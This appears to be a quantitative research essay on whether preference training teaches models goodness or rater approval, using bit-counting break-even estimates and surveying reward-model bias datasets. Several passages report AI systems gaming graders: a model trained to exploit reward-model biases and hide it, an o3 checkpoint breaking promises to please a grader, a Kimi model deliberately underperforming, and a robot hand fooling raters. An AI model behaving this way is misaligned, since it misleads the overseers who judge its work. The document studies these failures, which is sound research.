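When disagreement cases are a small share of the data, the formula simplifies. Each case is worth about

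(1 − 2r) · log₂((1 − r)/r)

bits to the approval target. To see why, consider four disagreement cases with a random error rate of 25%. On average, three of the labels follow the raters' mistake. The approval target gave each of these labels a probability of about 75% and the goodness target gave it about 25%, so each is three times as probable under approval, which is worth log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The fourth label goes the other way and costs approval 1.58 bits. The net gain is 3.17 bits from four cases, or 0.79 bits per case.

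Dividing Δ by this value gives the *break-even count*, the number of disagreement cases at which the approval target's better fit equals the prior gap. The table uses a random error rate of 25% and the three values of Δ from the previous section, which are illustrative, not measured.

| Prior gap Δ (illustrative) | Break-even count | Share of 100,000 comparisons | Share of 1 million comparisons |
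|---|---|---|---|
| 25 bits | about 32 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 bits | about 1,260 | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 100,000 bits | about 126,000 | out of reach | 15% |

The simplified formula becomes inaccurate when disagreement cases are common, because the goodness target then assigns a higher probability to errors, and each further error adds fewer bits. With a gap of 100,000 bits and a million comparisons, the full formula requires about 153,000 cases instead of 126,000. With only 100,000 comparisons, approval cannot make up the gap, because a hypothesis that is wrong a quarter of the time saves at most 0.19 bits per label compared with tossing a coin, or 19,000 bits in total.

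The break-even point varies between datasets because random errors don't fall evenly. With a gap of 1,000 bits, it would typically be within about 60 cases of the expected 1,260. Beyond that point, an average of only 13 more cases puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the approval target.

Correct labels on the same kind of comparison offset these errors. Suppose that in the dataset with 2,000 disagreement cases, experts replace the ordinary raters on 500 and choose the better response, apart from the usual random errors. Nothing in the text shows which comparisons the experts labelled. Their 500 labels cancel out 500 of the other 1,500, leaving a net 1,000 cases worth less than 800 bits. With Δ at 1,000, the goodness target now wins, even though the raters' mistakes still outnumber the experts' corrections three to one.

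### Why larger datasets favour approval

The break-even count stays roughly the same as the dataset grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the data. With Δ at 1,000 and random errors at 25%, disagreement cases must make up about 15% of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons for approval to break even, but only 0.013% of a dataset of 10 million.

So better raters don't necessarily make the model learn goodness. Suppose a developer trains its raters better, which cuts the share of disagreement cases from 2% to 0.2%, but also expands the dataset from 100,000 comparisons to a million. Both datasets contain 2,000 disagreement cases, so the model learns approval either way.

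Talking with Wentworth in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre wondered whether a trillion labelled examples of happy situations might be enough to pin down happiness in every way that matters. That many examples would rule out many wrong concepts, but even if approval took 100,000 more bits to describe than goodness, the model would learn approval instead if the labeller made a predictable mistake in one in every eight million examples.

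Statisticians expect this behaviour from any method that trades simplicity against fit. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of fitting polynomials to noisy points from an exponential curve. With few points, the best description uses a simple polynomial and treats the remaining differences as noise. With more points, a closer fit saves more bits than the extra complexity adds, so the method chooses polynomials of higher and higher degree. Preferring a simple hypothesis is a good strategy for small samples, but the method may replace that hypothesis as the sample grows.

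Some evidence suggests that neural networks also have such thresholds. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn in discrete pieces, such as a single fact or algorithm. They assume that a network learns a piece once the training set contains a certain number of examples, τ, that use it. If a share p of the examples use the piece, the network needs τ/p examples in total, so a piece that is ten times rarer requires a dataset ten times larger.

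They tested the idea on a dataset that mixed 500 small tasks, some far more common than others. In each task, the network had to say whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to 5 million, networks learned rarer tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each task had a rough data threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded.

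A rare rater error could become learnable in the same way as the dataset grows. But unlike a learner with the goodness target, these networks had no simpler rule that already gave mostly correct answers. Michaud and colleagues also found that real language models usually improve on a given prediction gradually, over several model sizes, so the change from goodness to approval might be less abrupt than the formula suggests.

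### Random errors protect the goodness target

The value of a disagreement case falls quickly as random errors become more common, because a wrong label is weak evidence of a predictable bias when raters often choose the worse response at random. At a random error rate of 5%, a case is worth 3.8 bits, and about 260 cases are enough to overcome a gap of 1,000 bits. At 35%, a case is worth only 0.27 bits, and it takes about 3,700 cases. At 45%, it takes about 34,500.

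Research on learning from noisy labels has arrived at a similar relationship. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) discusses a result by Angluin and Laird about a learner that picks whichever hypothesis makes the fewest mistakes on randomly corrupted labels. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses and with 1/(1 − 2r)². The logarithm plays the same role as Δ, since it measures how many bits it takes to single out one hypothesis. And when r is fairly close to one half, the break-even count is approximately

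0.35 · Δ/(1 − 2r)²

which depends on noise in the same way.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same factor for preference data. For a version of DPO that corrects for random flips, they prove an upper bound on the error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping the bound the same when a quarter of the labels are flipped therefore takes four times as much data. They treat this as a drawback because they assume the labels would be right without the flips. When the labels also contain systematic errors, the noise slows the learning of those errors too.

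A common way to reduce noise is to ask several raters about each comparison and take the majority view. If their random errors are independent, three raters with an error rate of 25% have a majority error rate of about 16%. The majority still makes the systematic errors, because the raters share them. With the cleaner labels, each disagreement case is worth 1.67 bits instead of 0.79, so it takes only about 600 cases to overcome a gap of 1,000 bits. Adding two more raters to every comparison in an existing dataset can therefore make the model learn approval instead of goodness. On a fixed budget, using three raters makes this less likely, because the developer can afford only a third as many comparisons. That leaves a third as many disagreement cases, which are worth fewer bits in total even though each one is worth more.

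So far, every comparison has had the same random error rate. Sun and colleagues assume, more realistically, that raters make more errors when the two responses are close in quality. In their illustration, raters get between 67% and 84% of labels right, depending on how discerning they are and how much the responses differ. If the rate varies and the learner can tell which comparisons are clear-cut, the break-even count falls. Suppose that half of the disagreement cases have a random error rate of 5% and the other half 45%. The average rate is still 25%, but each case is now worth 1.93 bits on average, so about 520 cases make up a gap of 1,000 bits. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the half with the 5% rate, where almost all raters give the same wrong answer.

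### Biases too weak to change the winner

Up to now, a comparison has counted as evidence only if the targets predict different winners, but they can also predict the same winner with different probabilities. Suppose raters would choose a short, accurate answer over a long, padded one 70% of the time if they ignored length, but their preference for long answers reduces this to 55%. Both targets predict that the short answer wins, so this isn't a disagreement case, but the approval target predicts the labels a little better.

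If the goodness target gives a response a probability g of winning and the approval target correctly gives it a probability a, the comparison is worth

a · log₂(a/g) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − g))

bits to the approval target on average. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which developers also use to measure how far a policy has moved from its starting model. For a disagreement case with random errors at 25%, a is 0.25 and g is 0.75 for the better response, and the result is 0.79 bits, as before. For the liking for long answers, a is 0.55 and g is 0.70, and the result is about 0.07 bits. It takes about 14,000 comparisons like this to overcome a gap of 1,000 bits, or 11 times as many as it takes disagreement cases.

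Halving the strength of a weak bias divides its value by about four. If raters' preference for length reduced the short answer's chances only from 70% to 62.5%, it would take about 54,000 comparisons for the model to learn approval instead of goodness.

Weak biases can decide the outcome because they may affect far more comparisons than outright mistakes do. Few questions are about the capital of Vanuatu, but two responses nearly always differ in length. A bias also provides evidence for approval over goodness when it favours the better response. If the better answer is longer, a preference for length might raise its chances of being chosen from 70% to 82%, which gives about 0.05 bits of evidence. If length affects every comparison this strongly, and the better answer is the longer one half of the time, approval overcomes a gap of 1,000 bits after about 16,000 comparisons, even if none of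 them is a disagreement case.

The number of bits a bias contributes also depends on how well the learner can predict when it applies. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, the overall preference for that response rises from 50% to 53%. Each comparison then contributes only 0.0026 bits, so it takes about 385,000 comparisons for approval to gain 1,000 bits. If the data showed which raters were under strain, the learner could predict a 65% preference for those raters and 50% for the rest. Each label from a strained rater would then contribute 0.066 bits, and about 76,000 comparisons in total would be enough.

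The formula also assumes that random errors in different labels are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters often work in groups that share an employer and working conditions. In their illustration, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. An ideal Bayesian learner given the groupings would discount the labels accordingly. The usual training loss adds up the labels as though they were independent, so a mistake shared by a group of raters counts as much as the same mistake made separately by as many unconnected people.

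### Data good enough for goodness and too noisy for approval

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* relies on noise to keep a model from learning approval instead of goodness. Wentworth assumes that any process for collecting data on what people want is an imperfect stand-in for their values, and supposes that the resulting data are very noisy. A pretrained model that already has a simple representation of human values can use it to predict such data fairly well. If the noise is heavy enough, the model never learns that modelling the data-collection process would give better predictions.

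The data must therefore be good enough to point the model at human values and too noisy to reveal how the raters work. Wentworth doubted that any data meet both conditions ("This window may not even exist"). His estimate of a 10–20% chance of success is a judgement rather than a calculation.

Tyre described a similar requirement in the conversation with Wentworth. An AI that learns that stabbing and shooting people are bad should generalise to the idea that violating people's bodily autonomy is bad. If it generalises too little, it may avoid the particular knives it saw in training but use others. If it generalises so far that it models the rating process, it learns from every label to satisfy the raters.

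The break-even formula can be used to work out the range, with the addition of a third hypothesis on which the labels are coin tosses. This hypothesis takes no bits to specify and one bit per label to correct. Suppose that the goodness target takes 200 bits to specify and the approval target takes 1,000 more, that the random error rate is 25%, and that 2% of comparisons are disagreement cases. The goodness target then mispredicts 26% of the labels. These are the total numbers of bits for datasets of three sizes:

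| Comparisons | Coin tosses | Goodness target | Approval target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **1,000** | 1,027 | 2,011 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | **16,735** | 17,426 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 82,875 | **82,328** |

With 1,000 comparisons, the labels don't contain enough evidence that the raters are tracking anything. The goodness target takes 200 bits to describe and saves 0.173 bits per comparison relative to coin tosses, so it gives a shorter total description than coin tosses after about 1,150 comparisons. The approval target takes another 1,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.0155 bits per comparison, so it gives a shorter total description than the goodness target after about 64,600. Between these two numbers, the goodness target gives the shortest description.

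We can also fix the dataset size and vary the noise, which is closer to Wentworth's description. With 100,000 comparisons and the other numbers unchanged, the model learns goodness if the random error rate is between about 30% and 47%. Below that range, the systematic errors are detectable in the labels, and above it, the labels contain almost no information.

More random error raises both ends of the range by a similar factor. If the random error rate rises from 25% to 35%, both ends roughly triple, the lower from 1,150 comparisons to about 3,300 and the upper from 64,600 to about 191,000. A developer with 100,000 comparisons, previously above the range, would now be inside it, while one with 2,000 would drop below it.

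The width depends much more on Δ and on the share of disagreement cases. If the share is 10% instead of 2%, the range shrinks to between about 1,700 and 14,300 comparisons, and at about 29% it disappears. Wentworth expected most objectives people use for training to be bad enough that even a little data would distinguish them from human values. In the formula, these objectives have a large share of disagreement cases. He thought developers might still find an objective that works by trying several and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want. But this selection also relies on fallible human judgement, and the main failure he expected was an AI that only appears to work.

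If Δ is 25 bits instead of 1,000, the range runs only from about 1,150 to 1,620 comparisons, even with 2% disagreement cases. It disappears when the share of disagreement cases reaches about 2.7%. If Δ is zero or negative, there is no range.

Pretraining can lower both ends of the range. A review published beneath *Alignment By Default* restates Wentworth's idea as a claim that pretraining reduces the number of labels a learner needs. The reviewer adds that it cannot reduce that number to zero. If pretraining reduces the information needed to specify goodness from 5,000 bits to 200, for instance, the lower end falls from about 29,000 comparisons to 1,150. Pretraining may also teach the model how people make mistakes. If that reduces Δ from 1,000 bits to 25, the upper end falls from 64,600 comparisons to about 1,620. Wentworth's proposal therefore needs pretraining to teach the model a lot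 about human values and much less about human error.

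## Targets in between: goodness plus a list of rater biases

The break-even counts so far come from comparing two targets, but a learner can also combine parts of both. It can keep the goodness target and add separate rules for particular rater errors, such as "raters like longer answers". This combination is the *listed-bias target*. It predicts the errors its rules cover and treats the rest as noise.

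Each rule only has to save as many bits as it takes to state. If the rule about length takes 25 bits, it needs about 32 errors caused by length, because each saves 0.79 bits when the random error rate is 25%. A realistic rule may take more bits. "The longer answer wins" would mispredict every comparison in which raters can see that the shorter answer is much better, so the rule also has to specify how much quality raters will give up for length. But even a 50-bit rule would need only 64 errors, compared with the 1,260 that the approval target needs to overcome a gap of 1,000 bits.

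### Number and variety

A list gets longer with every new kind of error, while a full model of the rater may cover many kinds at once. In a dataset of a million comparisons with 2,000 disagreement cases, a target that predicts all the systematic errors saves about 1,580 bits compared with the goodness target. The table shows how much of this saving remains after subtracting the length of the description, if the rater model takes 1,000 bits, each rule takes 25, and the errors are divided evenly among the biases.

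| Different biases | Errors from each | Net saving of listed-bias target | Net saving of approval target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | **1,455 bits** | 580 bits |
| 20 | 100 | **1,080 bits** | 580 bits |
| 40 | 50 | 580 bits | 580 bits |
| 50 | 40 | 330 bits | **580 bits** |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | **580 bits** |

With up to 40 biases, goodness plus a list of biases needs fewer bits than approval. With 100 biases, no single rule saves as many bits as it takes to state, because correcting 20 errors saves only about 16 bits. The listed-bias target then becomes the plain goodness target, and approval needs the fewest bits because one rater model explains all 100 biases together.

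More generally, a bias that causes n errors adds 25 bits or 0.79n bits to the case for a rater model, whichever is smaller. The 25 bits are the length of the rule that the rater model makes unnecessary. If the bias causes too few errors for a rule to be worth adding, the rater model instead saves the 0.79n bits needed to encode those errors as noise. Approval wins when these contributions, summed over all the biases, exceed Δ.

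Once a bias has caused 32 errors, more errors of the same kind add nothing to the case for approval. If raters wrongly choose the longer answer 100,000 times, those errors contribute 25 bits, the same as 32 errors would. Twenty biases can contribute at most 500 bits, but 100 biases reach 1,000 bits with only 13 errors each. The break-even count of 1,260 errors is therefore a minimum, and it is enough only if no bias accounts for many more than 32 of them. A larger dataset helps approval against the list only if it contains new kinds of error, or more errors of kinds that were rare before.

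This assumes that the rater model predicts all the biases. If it predicts only 30 out of 50, the learner needs rules for the other 20, and the total is 1,500 bits, which is more than the 1,250 bits needed to list all 50 rules.

A rater model can be shorter than a list only if the facts in it combine. The gap of 1,000 bits stood for perhaps 40 facts about the raters at 25 bits each, and if each fact predicted one bias, the model would be a list of 40 rules. But 20 of the facts might be subjects the raters can't check, and the other 20 might be features that impress them when they can't check, such as confident wording or a long list of citations. The 40 facts would then predict 400 kinds of error, one for each pairing of subject and feature, including the liking for confident answers about capitals. A list with a rule for each pairing would take 10,000 bits. Making every rule depend on whether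 raters can check the subject would save most of those bits, but the list would then effectively be a model of the rater.

If pretraining has supplied most of the rater model and Δ is only 25 bits, the whole model takes as many bits as one rule, and approval has the advantage over the list once there are two common biases. If Δ is zero or negative, the list never has an advantage.

### Memorised exceptions and ready-made characters

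The narrowest rule covers a single comparison, such as "in number 48,213, the raters chose Luganville". Picking one comparison out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is about 17 for a dataset of 100,000 and 20 for a million. The goodness target already gives that label a probability of about 25%, so encoding it without a special rule takes 2 bits. Memorising the error would save those 2 bits but add about 17, even in the smaller dataset.

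Memorising an error saves bits only if correcting it would take more than log₂ N bits. This requires a random error rate below one in N, which means fewer than one random error on average in the whole dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, two memorised errors take 33 bits, so a 25-bit rule is shorter as soon as it covers two errors. Memorising can still save bits when many raters have labelled the same comparison, because one pointer covers all their labels. In a dataset of this size, the pointer saves more bits than it uses after about 21 labels.

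Neural networks show a comparable trade-off. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) considers networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, so a general solution is more efficient above a critical dataset size.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied the number of different tasks instead. In one experiment, they trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences of balls drawn from urns, each with its own mix of ball types. A network could predict the next ball by identifying which urn from training the sequence came from, or by estimating the mix from the balls drawn so far. The networks behaved as though they had a list of urns when there were few in training, but estimated the mix when there were many.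 A Bayesian model with three free parameters, which trades fit against complexity, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

At intermediate numbers of urns, the networks first used the general method, then switched to the list as training continued. The list fitted the training sequences better, and with enough training this outweighed its complexity. Something similar could happen if a rater model is slightly wrong about some biases. With enough labels, the improvement in fit from adding separate rules to correct it would outweigh the added complexity. But if the rater model already predicts every bias, adding a list would not improve the fit.

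A learner might also use a ready-made character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. The Luganville label fits a people-pleaser better than a careful expert, so rater errors can change which character training selects. Choosing a character may take very few bits because the model already has it, but it comes from stories and web pages and won't match a particular pool of raters exactly. Suppose a people-pleaser takes 25 more bits to specify than a careful expert, and predicts 1,200 of the 2,000 errors in the dataset above and none that the raters don't make. It then saves about 925 bits net, more than the full rater model does.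 *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports part of this account. Researchers fine-tuned assistants on stories about human characters, and the assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

### Biases that the labels never contained

A listed-bias target and an approval target can predict the same labels equally well and still lead to different behaviour later. If the raters liked long, confident answers and developers then used the model to write software, a model with the listed-bias target would write long, confident explanations of its code but still aim for code that works. A model with the approval target would also exploit mistakes that no rater made in the training data. If it predicted that raters would run the tests but never look for security holes, it would have no reason to fix a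 hole that the tests don't reveal.

We can therefore tell the targets apart by holding out some biases from training and seeing whether the model exploits them anyway. The model needs information about the held-out biases from another source, because otherwise it would fail to exploit them whichever target it had learned.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in its 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalise health answers that suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but five of these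 biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the five they had left out.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO for the second stage. They sampled several responses to each prompt, sometimes instructing the model to maximise the reward model's score, and counted how many biases each response exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the two responses with the highest counts to the two with the lowest. This made it exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often. When they instead trained it to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-out ones less than it had after training on the documents. They suspect that their filter missed some responses that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and that imitating these taught the model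 not to exploit those biases.

The documents made the approval target unusually short to describe because they put all the biases under one heading, "what reward models like". Referring to that heading might take 25 bits, while separate rules for the 46 trained biases would take 1,150. The experiment shows that a model which has read what its raters like can go from exploiting some of their biases to exploiting others. It doesn't show that ordinary preference labels would lead a model to adopt the approval target. It also doesn't show that the model would discover new biases for itself, since it had already read about all five biases held out of the second stage.

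Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that the documents didn't mention. They gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. A model aiming at approval should follow the preference more often when the article attributes it to a reward model than when the article attributes it to, say, an academic reviewer. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used Anthropic's Haiku model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. So the evidence that these models had a general aim of pleasing reward models is much weaker for biases they had only just learned about.

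Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a test that more cleanly separates a general aim for approval from a fixed list of biases. They trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. One copy read that the automated grader of its code prefers one arbitrary style, such as single quotation marks, and that users prefer another, such as double. The other copy read the reverse. If the model had learned only a fixed list of biases, both copies would write code in the same style, but if it aimed at the grader's approval, each copy would use the style it had read was the grader's preference.

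They applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose between the early and late checkpoints. When the documents instead put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, or either of them in conflict with EU law, the model's preference between the two sides changed comparatively little over the run.

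The researchers also tested whether the model would break an explicit promise to finish a task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when it had read the reverse. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. No list of old biases would explain such a large response to new claims about the grader. This model learned from automated graders, so the result shows that reward training can produce a general aim at approval, but not how often training on human preference labels does.

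Training a model on one form of cheating can teach it a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without teaching it to care what graders want in general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to exploit their graders. The trained version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Kimi may have learned mostly narrow tricks, but it may also have failed to use what the documents taught it.

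The test can't easily separate these explanations. The same researchers note in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* that models often didn't mention the planted facts during a task, even though they could state them when asked. Documents can also teach something their writers didn't intend. When the researchers tried to teach Kimi that a high benchmark score would lead developers to erase some of its abilities, it sometimes reasoned that the developers had already erased them and deliberately gave worse answers. The researchers did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after the document training, so they can't rule out other side effects.

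### Learning the raters' mistakes one at a time

Wentworth has argued that a model can learn to predict raters' errors one at a time, without first understanding the raters fully, and he thinks this already happens. His example is a robot hand that was trained on human comparisons to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the raters as though it was holding the ball. It could do this by learning one fact about what raters can see, without any general understanding of people.

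One reply is that errors learned this way are a milder failure, since a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear is much less alarming than one that works out how to threaten or bribe its raters. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also discourages behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce. Wentworth answered that threats and bribes are poor ways for current models to get high ratings, and that tricking the raters works better. He also expected many of the mistakes to go unnoticed. Raters may reward detailed citations that nobody has time to check, or a popular falsehood that the developers believe too.

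The reply is right about how far the damage spreads, because a listed-bias target goes wrong in the ways its raters did. A developer who knows about a bias can therefore test for it and correct the labels, but this helps little with a bias nobody has noticed. A single rule can also do a lot of harm if it makes a model invent citations.

Research on sycophancy gives some support to the piecemeal view. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that models represent sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise along different directions in their internal activity, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken either without affecting the other. Baez and colleagues, whose probes had shown more separation in Llama than in Gemma, also added such directions to the models' activity to change their behaviour. In Gemma, the direction for giving in on facts affected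 opinions about as much as the direction for giving in on opinions did. In Llama, the opinion direction changed how often the model adopted the user's opinion by 59 percentage points, while the fact direction changed it by 19.

A list of rules would produce separate directions, but a general aim could too. A person who wants to be liked may agree with some people and praise others, using different skills for the same motive. A shared direction doesn't establish a general aim either. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature in Llama that was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the documents about them. They interpreted this as a sign of a common mechanism, but in the original model the same feature is active mainly on technical text, including chemistry.

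A model that begins with a list of rater biases may later learn a more general aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the term "kludge" for a mixture of narrow aims that together earn high reward. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says such a mixture might include writing sycophantic remarks and hardcoding the answers to test cases. Narrow aims do badly in a new training environment where none of them applies. If the model knows what would score well there, training strengthens whatever more general aim leads it to act on that knowledge. Each such environment therefore favours a general aim at reward over another addition to the list.

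This pressure depends on training being varied enough. *The behavioral selection model* considers it highly plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, perhaps one reward model and some test cases, in which case a model with one narrow aim for each kind could earn nearly all the available reward. It also suggests that a model could keep the aims developers intended if it also had a less influential set of narrow aims that earned the reward the intended ones missed. This combination is close to the listed-bias target. Whether preference data would favour that target over approval depends on how many different mistakes the raters make.

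## Systematic errors in real preference datasets

With a prior gap of 1,000 bits and random errors at 25%, it takes about 1,260 disagreement cases for approval to beat the plain goodness target. Whether a real dataset contains that many depends on its size and how often its raters share a mistake. The sizes of public datasets are easy to find, but researchers have directly measured the rate of shared mistakes for only a few kinds of error.

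### Dataset sizes

Developers keep most of their preference data private. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The best-documented datasets, with rounded sizes, include these:

| Dataset | Year | Who gave the labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | 2020 | Contractors | 65,000 |
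| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers | 170,000 |
| Meta's data for Llama 2 (private) | 2023 | Contractors | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Contractors | 40,000 |
| Meta's Community Alignment | 2025 | Annotators in five countries | 200,000, each between four responses |
| A public release from Chatbot Arena | 2025 | Visitors to the site | 140,000 |
| Skywork's SynPref-40M | 2025 | Mostly AI models | 40 million |

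The 1,260 cases would be about 3% of HelpSteer3-Preference, 0.7% of HH-RLHF and 0.09% of the Llama 2 data. In SynPref-40M they would be one comparison in 32,000.

### What agreement between raters measures

Dataset builders usually report how often raters agree. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF only about 63% of the time.

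These figures give a rough estimate of the random error rate. Two raters who err independently at rate r agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − r)² + r². Agreement of 73% implies an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%, the rate used in most of the calculations so far.

The agreement rate between raters doesn't measure how many systematic errors a dataset contains. On an ordinary comparison with random errors at 25%, three-quarters of raters choose the better response, and two raters agree 62.5% of the time. On the question about Vanuatu, three-quarters choose the worse response, Luganville, and two raters agree just as often. A dataset in which 20% of comparisons are disagreement cases therefore has the same agreement rate as a dataset with none.

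Differences in taste also lower agreement, so the estimates of r are probably too high where raters want different things. Asking the same person twice is one way to separate taste from error. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at repeated ratings in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' responses, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure for similar prompts was 36%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Most of this inconsistency looks like random error.

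Raters can also agree fairly well while making the same mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in model outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The second score is respectable, but the paper's own careful check of the same kind of output showed that factual errors were among those crowdworkers missed most often.

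### Lists, length and other tastes

Finding systematic errors requires something to compare the labels with. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that raters and reward models might like too much: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. They began with 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, on which developers have trained many open reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. (Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, although AI models helped to produce parts of the collection.)

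A response with a list may also be better in other ways, so they then isolated each feature. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote it again to remove it, so the two versions had nearly the same content. Three people judged each pair. On average, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the features (−0.12), so people were, if anything, a little less likely to choose the padded or jargon-filled version. For four reward models trained on the Skywork data, the correlation was +0.36. Across reward models and AI judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39% of pairs.

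A reward model that had learned the approval target would agree with the human majority far more often than this. These models seem to have learned crude rules from features that correlate with winning in the training data, and applied those rules where human raters wouldn't. That is a failure to learn goodness, but not evidence that they learned to predict raters.

Few of the choices in this study are clearly mistakes. Someone who prefers a numbered list to a paragraph with the same content would probably still prefer it after learning everything relevant, so that preference is a taste. Length is harder to classify. A rater who chooses a longer answer because it seems more thorough has made a mistake if the extra text is padding, but a rater who enjoys detail has not. A rater also makes a mistake by choosing an answer because jargon or vagueness makes it seem more expert or complete than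 it is.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found another case of this kind without deciding in advance what to look for. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find how the responses in a dataset differ and which differences predict the raters' choices. In data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models, they found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. But a user who asks for something toxic and votes for the model that provides it may have made no mistake about what they wanted, and instead disagrees with the developer about what should count as good.

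The total depends heavily on where we draw the line between taste and error, because formatting affects so many comparisons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that one response has more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs from general Arena data, 47% in MultiPref, and 20% in PRISM, which concentrates on value-laden topics. Suppose that structured responses win 65.5% of such pairs in the Arena release of 140,000 votes, as they did in the Skywork sample, and that well-informed people would split evenly. Each such pair then favors the approval target by 0.07 bits, for a total of about 7,000 bits. If liking structure is a taste, the goodness target includes it too, and the approval target gains no advantage.

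### Agreement with users who are wrong

Preferring a response because it confirms a false belief is more clearly a mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this mistake in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held equal. Any one feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful responses.

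A six-point shift from an even split provides only about 0.01 bits per comparison, so gaining 1,000 bits would take about 96,000 comparisons in which only one response matched the user's beliefs. The shift also includes cases in which the user was right and the matching response should have been preferred.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated agreement with users' valid claims from agreement with their invalid ones. It took up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader assessed whether each claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, the winning response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and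 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was justified. For example, the gap in HH-RLHF was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim.

To count mistakes, we need the comparisons in which exactly one response agreed with something it should have challenged:

| Dataset | Comparisons graded | Only the winner wrongly agreed | Only the loser wrongly agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
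| HH-RLHF | 18,064 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 2.3 points |
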